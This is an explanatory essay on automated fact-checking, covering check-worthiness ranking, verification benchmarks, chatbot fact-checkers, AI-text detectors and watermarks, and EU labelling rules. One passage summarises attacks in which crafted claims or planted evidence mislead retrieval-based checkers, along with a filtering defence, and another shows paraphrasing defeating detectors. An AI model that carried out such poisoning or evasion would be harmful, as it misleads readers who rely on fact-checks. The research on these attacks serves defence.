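Blocking only check-worthy statements would be narrower but hardly better. It would let most opinions through but remove both true and false claims about jobs, spending and voting records, which are the claims the public most needs to hear and test.

### Choosing what human checkers read

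Check-worthiness systems are more useful for deciding what people should check first. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the data behind ClaimBuster, an early automated fact-checking system. Students, professors and journalists sorted 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in presidential debates into three groups. The table shows the results for the 22,281 sentences on which the most reliable participants reached a majority.

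| Label | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 66% | "We need to cut the business tax rate in America." |
| Factual but unimportant | 10% | "I was Governor of Georgia for four years." |
| Factual and worth checking | 24% | The country lost 163,000 jobs in the last month |

The sentence about business tax clearly takes a side, so a claim detector should accept it, but a check-worthiness system should skip it. Sentences that mix opinion with an important fact do count as worth checking.

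The hard part is deciding which claims are important. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, notes that some definitions of a check-worthy claim depend on public interest, while others require only a checkable statement about the world. Professional fact-checkers also disagree. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compared the choices of nine fact-checking outlets on four debates from the 2016 election. Of the 5,415 sentences, 880 were selected by at least one outlet, 57 by five or more, and only one by all nine. Each outlet followed its own editorial priorities, and a system trained on one outlet's choices would learn those priorities too. This could matter on a contested topic if the outlet checks one side more often.

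This disagreement limits how well any software can score. In 2018, CheckThat!, an annual research competition, asked teams to rank sentences from political debates and speeches by how urgently they needed checking. Rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranking, finding the share of sentences so far that are check-worthy each time a check-worthy one appears, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the best English system scored 0.18, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018).

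Later results look much better, although they are not directly comparable. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) contains 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy. The two best models trained on this collection were right about 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the best general-purpose language model without special training. The two trained models were about 97% accurate on formal text but 87% to 88% accurate on informal text such as social media posts, where they often missed sarcastic or implied claims. On four new languages, overall accuracy fell to between 81% and 87%.

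The result for formal text may overstate how well models identify check-worthy claims. The check-worthy examples came from fact-checking articles, while the others were Wikipedia sentences, which the researchers treated as common knowledge. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising an encyclopedia's style.

*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) tested newer general-purpose models, giving each a set of criteria and six examples. On 2,740 sentences from the 2016 debates in the ClaimBuster data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.69 for check-worthy statements, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.63. On a smaller CheckThat! test from 2024, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.76.

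These models may understand the statements well and still disagree with the annotators about which ones matter. Amatya and colleagues addressed this by finding labelled sentences similar to each new one and correcting the model's score by its average error on them:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score).

Here the label is 1 for a check-worthy sentence and 0 for any other. A correction based on ten similar sentences raised Claude's F1 to about 0.72 on the debates and 0.84 on the CheckThat! test. The correction can also move a score further from the right label. Annotators considered "I have no loans from Russia" worth checking, but Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave it a score of 0.30, too low to flag it, and a correction based on three similar sentences lowered the score to −0.33.

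The researchers were working on a problem at a fact-checking startup, where running a large model on every incoming claim would be too slow and expensive. Without correction, Gemma 3 4B flagged about 1,800 of the 2,740 debate sentences, including about 650 of the 725 that were check-worthy. A human team that read only the flagged sentences could skip a third of the text, but it would miss about 75 check-worthy sentences, and nearly two-thirds of what it read would not need checking.

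False alarms like these take up some of a checker's time but don't block anyone's speech, so a low threshold makes sense when the software is only selecting what checkers read. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) used a similarly cautious rule with human annotators, discarding a debate sentence only if all three judged it not worth checking. The rule still reduced 5,054 sentences to 700.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking process in which judging check-worthiness is only the first step. Checkers then look for earlier fact-checks of similar claims, gather evidence, reach a verdict and write an article explaining it. The 2026 competition focused on these later steps, with tasks on finding the scientific papers behind social media posts, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing the articles.

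In the imaginary city, a good check-worthiness system would flag the restaurant figure for checking. A checker who looked up only restaurant employment would find the figure correct. They would also need to look at the shops and the stadium to see why it is misleading.

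## Checking whether a claim is true

Automated fact-verification systems can do much of the work of finding evidence, such as the city's employment statistics, and comparing a claim with it. Detecting what a claim leaves out is harder, and most systems aren't designed to do it.

### From a text to a verdict

Suppose a campaign leaflet in the imaginary city reads, "The council raised the minimum wage last year. Since then the city has gained jobs, and its restaurants alone employ 300 more people." A typical system first splits the leaflet into claims it can check one at a time: the council raised the wage, the city has more jobs, and restaurants employ 300 more people. It also has to replace phrases such as "since then" with a date so that each claim makes sense on its own.

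The next step is claim matching, a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. If a fact-checker has already looked into the city's job figures, the system can reuse the verdict. But similar claims can have different answers, and a check of restaurant jobs from two years ago might match the leaflet almost perfectly. As Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026), a survey of logical methods for fact-checking, matching is a routine step, yet nobody has set a standard for when two claims count as the same.

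If nothing matches, the system searches official statistics, news articles or the web for evidence. A language model then compares the evidence with the claim and picks a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Here the statistics would support the claims about the wage and the restaurants and refute the one about total jobs. In the standard design, the system finally writes a justification for its verdict (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*).

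Professional fact-checkers also clarify what a claim means before they search for evidence. "The city has gained jobs" might refer to full-time jobs or all jobs, and to the past year or the past month. Fact-checkers also correct a published verdict when the evidence changes, for example because statisticians have revised the employment figures. Kekatos and colleagues found both practices largely missing from automated systems.

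### How accurate automated checkers are

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they did not have enough information. The main results cover 6,137 claims. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each rating and averaged the six scores.

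Without outside help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited web pages.

DeVerna and colleagues then used claim matching to give the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For 96% of claims, the article about that exact claim was among the three closest matches, and GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by copying it. The result shows that matching works very well once somebody has checked a claim, but it is much weaker evidence that models can judge a claim for themselves. GPT-4o could also copy verdicts when it searched the web, since it linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

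Other tests have the same flaw. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a collection of 3,000 political claims in which the evidence given to the software sometimes included the fact-checker's later analysis, or even the rating.

A stricter test requires good evidence as well as the right verdict. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a competition with 21 entries, a verdict counted only if its evidence met a quality threshold. The winning system succeeded on 63% of claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to claims that combine images and text. The rule gives no credit for lucky guesses, which would otherwise raise scores substantially when there are only a few possible verdicts.

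The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested scored low without help, but they date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Leaked answers are still a problem, because a stronger model can copy a verdict just as easily.

### What agreement with human checkers shows

Millions of people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. On X, a user can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected about 1.67 million such requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service, from February to September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

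The study later grew to 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that on those posts Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Replacing one fact-checker with Grok-3 would therefore lead to about as much disagreement as before.

Agreement measures only whether two verdicts are the same, so 58% agreement doesn't mean that Grok-3 is right 58% of the time or that it is as accurate as a professional. A program that copied one checker's published verdicts would always agree with that checker, even when the checker was wrong. Equal rates of agreement can also hide different kinds of error. For example, people might disagree mostly about borderline cases, while a machine sometimes gets an easy one badly wrong.

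Low agreement can also look worse than it is. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and one called a post true while the other called it false in only 13.6% of cases. They differed less sharply on the remaining third.

Even when the verdict matches, the reader may not get a good reason for it. Wack and Warren examined Grok's answers to requests from January and February 2026. They found that 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. By contrast, professional fact-checkers who sign the industry's code of principles must describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check.

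In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the chatbots improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. A wrong verdict could presumably mislead people just as much.

### How many flagged claims are really false

A checker can catch nearly all false claims and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for a worked example. The researchers needed to rate about 2.6 million posts on X, so they used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. The model scored each post from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), and the researchers used a threshold of 0.86 to class posts as misleading.

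In a test of this method on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated, the model caught 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the true or mostly true ones.

This weakness hardly shows in the model's overall accuracy on the test, which was about 89%, because about 91% of the test claims were false. A program that called every claim false would have been right more often than the model.

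If only 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the model flags about 92 of the false claims, but it also flags about 430 of the 900 true ones. Only about 18% of the 522 flagged claims are false.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the model catches and t the share of true claims that it recognises, then the share of flagged claims that are false is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)].

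The table applies this formula to GPT-5.4 mini and the full-sized GPT-5.4. At a threshold of 0.742, the full-sized model caught 90.8% of false claims and recognised 65.7% of true ones.

| False claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged by the mini model | Flagged claims that are false (mini) | Flagged claims that are false (full-sized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 482 | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 522 | 18% | 23% |
| 500 | About 700 | 66% | 73% |
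| 907 (as in the test) | 882 | 95% | 96% |

The larger model helps, but the share of false claims matters far more, and that share varies a lot between settings. Wack and Warren cite research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's ratings were "True" or "Mostly True", because fact-checkers look for falsehoods. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false for users, it rated 51.4% true. If Grok is usually right, its users seem to question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Posts that nobody has questioned probably include a smaller share of falsehoods.

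Raising the threshold would flag fewer true claims but miss more false ones. At 0.86, the mini model flags 92.3% of false claims and 47.8% of true ones, a gap of 44.5 percentage points. Chuai and colleagues report that the largest gap at any threshold is 62.5 points. The threshold with that gap must be higher than 0.86, because a lower one would flag at least 47.8% of true claims, limiting the gap to 52.2 points. It would therefore flag at most 92.3% of false claims, and so at most 29.8% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were false, at least 26% of the flagged claims would then be false, which is better than the 18% at 0.86 but still poor. For half of the flagged claims to be false, the model would have to flag only about 10% of true claims while still flagging about 92% of false ones.

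An earlier study led by Chuai, *Request a Note* (2025), found a better balance with a similar method. The method caught 80.0% of false claims and recognised 81.6% of true ones, so about 33% of flagged claims would be false in the same example. However, the test included only 49 true claims, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of true claims recognised is wide, from about 69% to 90%. Across that range, between 22% and 47% of flagged claims would be false.

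All these figures come from claims that PolitiFact checked, and PolitiFact tends to check true claims only if they sound doubtful, so the mini model might make fewer mistakes on everyday true statements. Chuai and colleagues treat its scores as a rough measure for comparing groups of posts, and do not present the posts it flags as verified misinformation.

False alarms can do harm. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a television clip of large protests in Boston. Someone proposed a note for Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, that wrongly dated the clip to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

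One remedy is to give flagged claims a slower second check before anyone labels them. Suppose this check correctly identifies 90% of the false claims it receives and 90% of the true ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Of the 522 flagged claims, about 83 false ones and 43 true ones would stay flagged, so 66% of the remaining flags would be right.

Platforms could also tell people when a doubted claim is true. Wack and Warren's data include 2,981 notes that Community Notes contributors wrote to confirm posts, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear under a post.

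### Opinions and new claims

No checker can show that the opinion "full-time workers deserve a wage they can live on" is true or false. Software that must choose between the two will still pick one. A better system can label the sentence uncheckable, then check any facts the opinion depends on, such as the local cost of rent and food.

Many texts fall between opinion and plain fact. Across all the posts Grok answered, Wack and Warren classed 20.0% of its verdicts as mixed and 2.1% as refusals to judge. A mixed verdict can be honest or too cautious. When Perplexity checked a sample of the claims that Grok had given mixed verdicts, it reached a conclusion on 167 and judged 100 of those accurate. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which describes a competition to verify climate claims against scientific papers, found that some types of disinformation were easier to check than others.

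A new claim may have a clear answer that nobody has published yet, so matching can't help check it. Most of the IBM generator's claims had no close match, even in a large collection of newspaper claims. DeVerna and colleagues mostly tested old claims and warned that models might do worse on breaking news.

Evidence from wartime supports that warning. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok still sometimes failed to spot manipulated material during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. Some of its accurate answers cited professional fact-checkers. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots, Grok and one Gemini model also correctly rejected two false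 stories by citing checks that Full Fact had already published.

Chatbots can spread a correction quickly, but often somebody has to write it first. Fact-checkers can help by publishing early, even if the first version only sets out what they know so far. Software can check some new claims directly against the underlying data. For example, the city's employment statistics would settle the claim about total jobs even if no journalist had checked it.

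### Missing and disputed evidence

Claims about published figures are the easiest to check this way. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' official filings and uses logic software to check the arithmetic. In a test, it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

Most claims have no such filing to check against. A claim might still be true if a search finds no support for it, since the evidence might be private, unpublished or in a language the system did not search. Kekatos and colleagues note that some systems built on databases of linked facts routinely treat missing support as a sign that a claim is false. The usual remedy is to allow the verdict "not enough information", but the system then has to determine when that verdict applies.

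One method, conformal prediction, uses claims with known answers to find a confidence level above which the system makes few enough mistakes. The system declines to answer when its confidence is below that level. Under certain assumptions, developers can guarantee with high probability that the error rate among its answers will stay below a chosen limit. The main assumption is that new claims resemble the ones used to set the level. A war or an unexpected election story can break that assumption when people most want an answer.

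Sometimes plenty of evidence exists but it conflicts. If two good studies disagree about whether the wage increase reduced employment in the city, calling the claim true or false would hide a real dispute. The choice of sources then matters a great deal. DeVerna and colleagues found that most websites cited by OpenAI's search models had high reliability ratings, but that the citations leaned towards sites popular with Democrats. The researchers could not tell whether the models or the available sources caused this lean.

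A system can at least show readers where reports conflict. For example, if five reports of an accident give different casualty figures, logic software can pick out the two that cannot both be right, but a person still has to decide which one to believe.

### What a text loses when software splits it

Suppose the leaflet had contained only two sentences: "The council raised the minimum wage last year. Restaurants now employ 300 more people." A system would split these into two claims, find support for both and pass the leaflet. But most readers would take the leaflet to mean that the higher wage created the jobs, and the system would miss that claim because it checks each sentence separately.

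A claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Chan and colleagues raise this objection, and Kekatos and colleagues accept it as a real limit of the methods they survey. More careful logic would not remove the limit, because logic can be used to test whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but not to predict which further conclusion a reader will draw. Kekatos and colleagues add that splitting a text into separate statements may preserve the truth of each one while losing what they imply together.

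Splitting a complicated sentence into smaller claims can make it easier to check, but it also introduces errors, and studies disagree about whether it helps overall. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no standard for deciding whether a set of smaller claims is faithful to the original.

A partial remedy is to write down the conclusion that a reader would probably draw and check it as an extra claim. Language models may be good at identifying that conclusion, since Yi found that they could usually work out what readers would conclude from a message. The checker would then look for evidence that the wage increase created the restaurant jobs, and might find out about the stadium. However, readers can draw different conclusions from the same text, and a system that attributes unintended meanings to a text will flag honest writing as misleading.

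### Text written to fool the checker

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the software. Liu and colleagues reviewed research on such attacks and concluded that attackers can write claims that lead a checker to the wrong verdict, even when the right evidence is available. Attackers can also plant false evidence where the checker will find it. Chatbots have already given voters false information from AI-generated websites, though it may not have been planted deliberately.

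Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, note that fewer than a quarter of the 53 attacks listed in the review have a matching defence. In their own experiments, planted evidence made a checker much less accurate. They built a filter that removes suspicious passages before the checker reads them, and on one of their two benchmarks it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance. The filter had little effect on results when there was no planted evidence. The planted text was in the material that the checker learned from, so the filter might do better or worse for a checker that searches the live web.

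A verdict that shows its sources gives readers some protection too, because they can notice that the evidence comes from an unknown website.

### Finding what a text leaves out

Some systems look for omissions directly. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. A model describes what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, and then from the full article. If the two conclusions differ substantially, the preview counts as misleading, even if everything in it is true.

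The researchers used this comparison to build a test from real news stories. Two large models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, labelled each preview, and the researchers kept only those the models agreed on. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels. The test contains 1,000 previews, half of them misleading. Another 5,000 served as training data for OMGuard, a detector based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B.

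| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews correctly passed | Flags that would be right if 10% of previews were misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 48% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 60% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% | 38% |

The last column applies the earlier formula to the published results. OMGuard catches the most misleading previews and matches the overall accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a model almost 30 times its size. But if only a tenth of previews were misleading, most of OMGuard's flags would be wrong, and the larger model would be the better choice for adding warnings automatically. OMGuard might still suit an editor who wants to review every doubtful headline before publication. The GLM model reasons before it answers, and like other reasoning models in the test, it often flagged harmless gaps as misleading.

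All of these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers removed the cases on which the two labelling models disagreed.

OMGuard also suggests a new headline that removes the false impression by adding at most three words. Most of the problems came from missing background, which a few words can often supply. Some came from the picture, and changing the headline could not fix those.

This approach needs a full article to compare with the preview, and a campaign claim usually has none. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that looks for facts missing from a news story in similar stories from the few days before it. OmiGraph splits all the stories into sentences and links related ones in a network. A language model then compares the story's sentences with those from the other coverage and describes why the writer might have left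 something out, such as to play down a political motive. A classifier uses the network to predict whether the story is misinformation.

Adding OmiGraph to existing detectors improved F1 by 5.4% and accuracy by 5.3% on average, across one English and one Chinese collection. The labels covered all kinds of misinformation, so the gains suggest that omissions are a useful clue but don't show how many omissions OmiGraph finds. OmiGraph also depends on other journalists having reported the missing facts. If every local newspaper had covered the restaurants and none had mentioned the shops, it would have no coverage of the shops to use for comparison.

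Even with all the facts about the imaginary city, a detector would have difficulty separating the fair argument about higher pay from the restaurant claim. Both leave out the lost shop jobs, so a detector that flagged every relevant omission would flag both. To separate them, it would need information about where people read each sentence and what else they have heard.

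## Recognising and labelling machine-written text

Because it is so hard to judge what a text leaves out, some companies and lawmakers have instead asked whether a machine wrote it. An authorship detector is a tool that estimates the answer. If the campaigner in the imaginary city writes a leaflet with a language model, and opponents of another wage increase write theirs without one, the detector would estimate whether a machine wrote each leaflet, not whether its claims are true.

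| Author | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Restaurants employ 300 more people | The city has more jobs than before |
| Person | Shops employ 800 fewer people | The increase cost 20,000 workers their jobs |

A perfect authorship detector would flag both claims in the first row and neither in the second. A platform that deleted every flagged claim would therefore remove a true claim in the first row and leave up a false one in the second.

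### Statistical detectors

Language models mostly pick words that they rate as likely, while people pick unlikely words more often. Some detectors measure this difference without any training on labelled examples. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, runs a text through a language model and calculates

score = Σ(log qₜ − mₜ) / √(Σvₜ).

Here qₜ is the probability that the model gives to the token at position t. If a model were choosing that token, the log-probability would have mean mₜ and variance vₜ. Machine-written text tends to score higher than human text, so the detector flags anything above a threshold. Companies rarely publish their chatbots' probabilities, so the detector usually has to use another model as a stand-in. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved on this score by learning from examples how to transform each log-probability before summing.

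Other detectors learn from texts labelled as human or machine. They do very well on text like their training data, but often much worse on other text. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tests several detectors trained on RAID, a large collection with text from 11 language models, on two other collections. The table shows how often each detector was right, including Binoculars, which needs no training.

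| Detector | RAID | Academic abstracts | Varied text in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 95% | 77% | 66% |
| Sandhan and colleagues' own detector | 96% | 98% | 51% |
| Binoculars | 83% | 97% | 71% |

On the varied collection, half of which was human-written, Sandhan and colleagues' detector was about as accurate as random guessing and caught only 4% of the machine text. The BERT classifier wrongly flagged 46% of human-written abstracts. If a tenth of the abstracts were machine-written, only about 19% of its flags would be right.

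Newer methods seem to cope better with unfamiliar models. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) adds a learned list of numbers to the internal signals of an existing language model, which makes human and machine text easier to tell apart. One version, trained on ChatGPT's writing and set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, caught all the ChatGPT texts in the test, 92% of those from Google's PaLM and 83% of those from Anthropic's Claude Instant. These models all date from around 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

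Editing was a bigger problem. At the same false-alarm rate, Liang and Li's detector caught 96.7% of unedited machine texts but only 23.6% after polishing, a form of paraphrasing. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 62.8% to 0.5%. Liang and Li's detector still caught about 91% of texts with small changes to letters and words. People can therefore often avoid detection by having a text reworded, though many polish their writing for innocent reasons.

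### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model puts into its choice of words. Suppose a model has written "Shop owners were" and gives "worried" a probability of 0.6 and "anxious" 0.4. Normally, a random number decides between them. In a method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the software instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then picks the word with the largest value of

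r^(1/p),

where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "worried" and 0.7 for "anxious", the values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "anxious". Over many sentences, each word still comes up as often as its probability implies, and readers notice nothing.

Anyone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a text. In text written without the key, r averages 0.5. In watermarked text, r averages 1/(1 + p) for a chosen word with probability p. This is about 0.67 when p is 0.5, but only 0.5 when p is 1, the same as in ordinary text. A watermark therefore works only if the text has places where the model could reasonably have chosen a different word.

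The same limit applies to the related method that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for its new Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's most famous book, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark has nothing to change. Statistics and names in a political claim leave similarly little room for changes.

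Low temperature settings weaken watermarks for the same reason. They push the most likely word's probability towards 1. When Liang and Li compared their detector with three kinds of watermark, the detector did better at a temperature of 0.3 and the watermarks did better at higher temperatures.

A watermark is also limited evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic explains that its key can show only that Claude was probably involved. Text without the watermark might come from a person or from another company's model. The key can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates an accurate article by a human journalist, the translation carries the watermark. Light editing probably leaves some of the pattern, but a complete rewrite removes it.

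### Why short claims are hard

Both methods add up weak evidence from many tokens, so a single short claim provides little evidence. Suppose each token of machine text raises a detector's score by 0.2 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation is the typical random variation between tokens. Over n tokens, the signal grows to 0.2n but the random variation grows only to √n. The average machine text then scores above the average human text by 0.2√n standard deviations of the total score.

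To flag only 1% of human texts, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. To catch 95% of machine texts, the machine average has to be another 1.64 above the threshold. The required length is therefore

n = (3.97 / 0.2)² ≈ 394 tokens,

or roughly 300 words. Claims from the newspaper version of the IBM generator averaged 12 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Machine texts caught at 1% false alarms |
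|---|---|
| 12 (average for the IBM newspaper version) | 5% |
| 24 (roughly the average for the other IBM version) | 9% |
| 200 | 69% |
| 394 | 95% |

This calculation is illustrative. It assumes that every token gives independent evidence, that human and machine scores vary equally, and that total scores follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for 12 tokens. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.2, since doubling it would cut the required length to a quarter.

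Still, 0.2 is a reasonable guess for the signal per token. Texts in Liang and Li's main test set averaged about 267 tokens. At that length, under the same assumptions, their catch rate of 96.7% implies a signal of about 0.25 per token. Their catch rate of 23.6% after polishing implies about 0.10. With that weaker signal, a detector would need around 1,600 tokens to reach a 95% catch rate.

Pooling posts from one account can give a detector enough text. At an average signal of 0.2 per token, 33 posts of 12 tokens each would be enough if a machine wrote all of them and each adds independent evidence. If the account's owner wrote half of the posts by hand, the average signal would fall to 0.1 and the detector would need about 130 posts. Even then, the result would apply to the account as a whole and would not identify which posts were machine-written. An operator who spreads posts across many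 accounts also leaves less text to pool from each.

Pooling posts also magnifies consistent mistakes. Suppose a person's natural style raises the score by 0.1 per token. The chance of a false alarm is then about 2% for one 12-token post, but about 37% for 33 posts pooled together. This could be unfair to whole groups of people, and Zhou and colleagues list bias against non-native English writers among the problems researchers have tried to fix.

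### Labels and warnings

Even if detection worked perfectly, a label might not make machine-written claims less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed the label was true.

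A label might still reduce how many people read a message. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it.

Warning people that a language model may be set up to persuade them seems to work better than telling them that a model wrote the text. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a language model about politics, some participants read that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then usually argued against the participant's view, on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second.

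The warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly either, so people seem to have become warier of persuasion without rejecting the technology.

The reduction of about half is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction would be closer to a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the average of 8.4 is very uncertain. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas people who see the same notice every day may stop reading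 it.

Warnings can also keep people from giving up mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one question, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

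Before the conversation, the researchers showed some participants a notice saying that the model's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. A stronger version added true information about the political donations or statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no notice and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one, so the stronger notice reduced persuasion by 28%. Of the people who saw no notice, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. People who saw the stronger notice also wrote more and argued back more.

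A third notice, which described AI systems as possibly biased without specifying a direction, had no measurable effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did work, perhaps because it raised the possibility that someone had told the model to persuade people, whereas this notice described bias as something developers were trying to correct. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess.

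Neither experiment tested whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. A warning that makes people resist a misleading claim about restaurant jobs might equally make them resist an accurate correction. Politicians could exploit this by accusing a fact-checking chatbot of favouring their opponents.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires both hidden marks and visible labels on some machine-written text. Companies that supply AI systems must mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI systems to publish text informing people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

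Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. A late amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment gave suppliers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, a period that is now over. It did not delay the duty to label published text.

Suppliers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to Search Engine Journal, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the part on marking. OpenAI had earlier dropped plans for its own watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less if it had one. The law firm Freshfields explains that the code requires watermarks only on text longer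 than 200 tokens. An average claim from the IBM generator would therefore be too short to need one.

The duty to label published text has no such minimum length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health and economic questions, and cover opinions as well as facts. Private letters and a chatbot's answer to one user do not count as published text, and the duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Platforms that only host other people's posts do not have to label them under this rule. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

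Under the largest exception, a publisher needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, including its factual accuracy, and a named person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. Organisations that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

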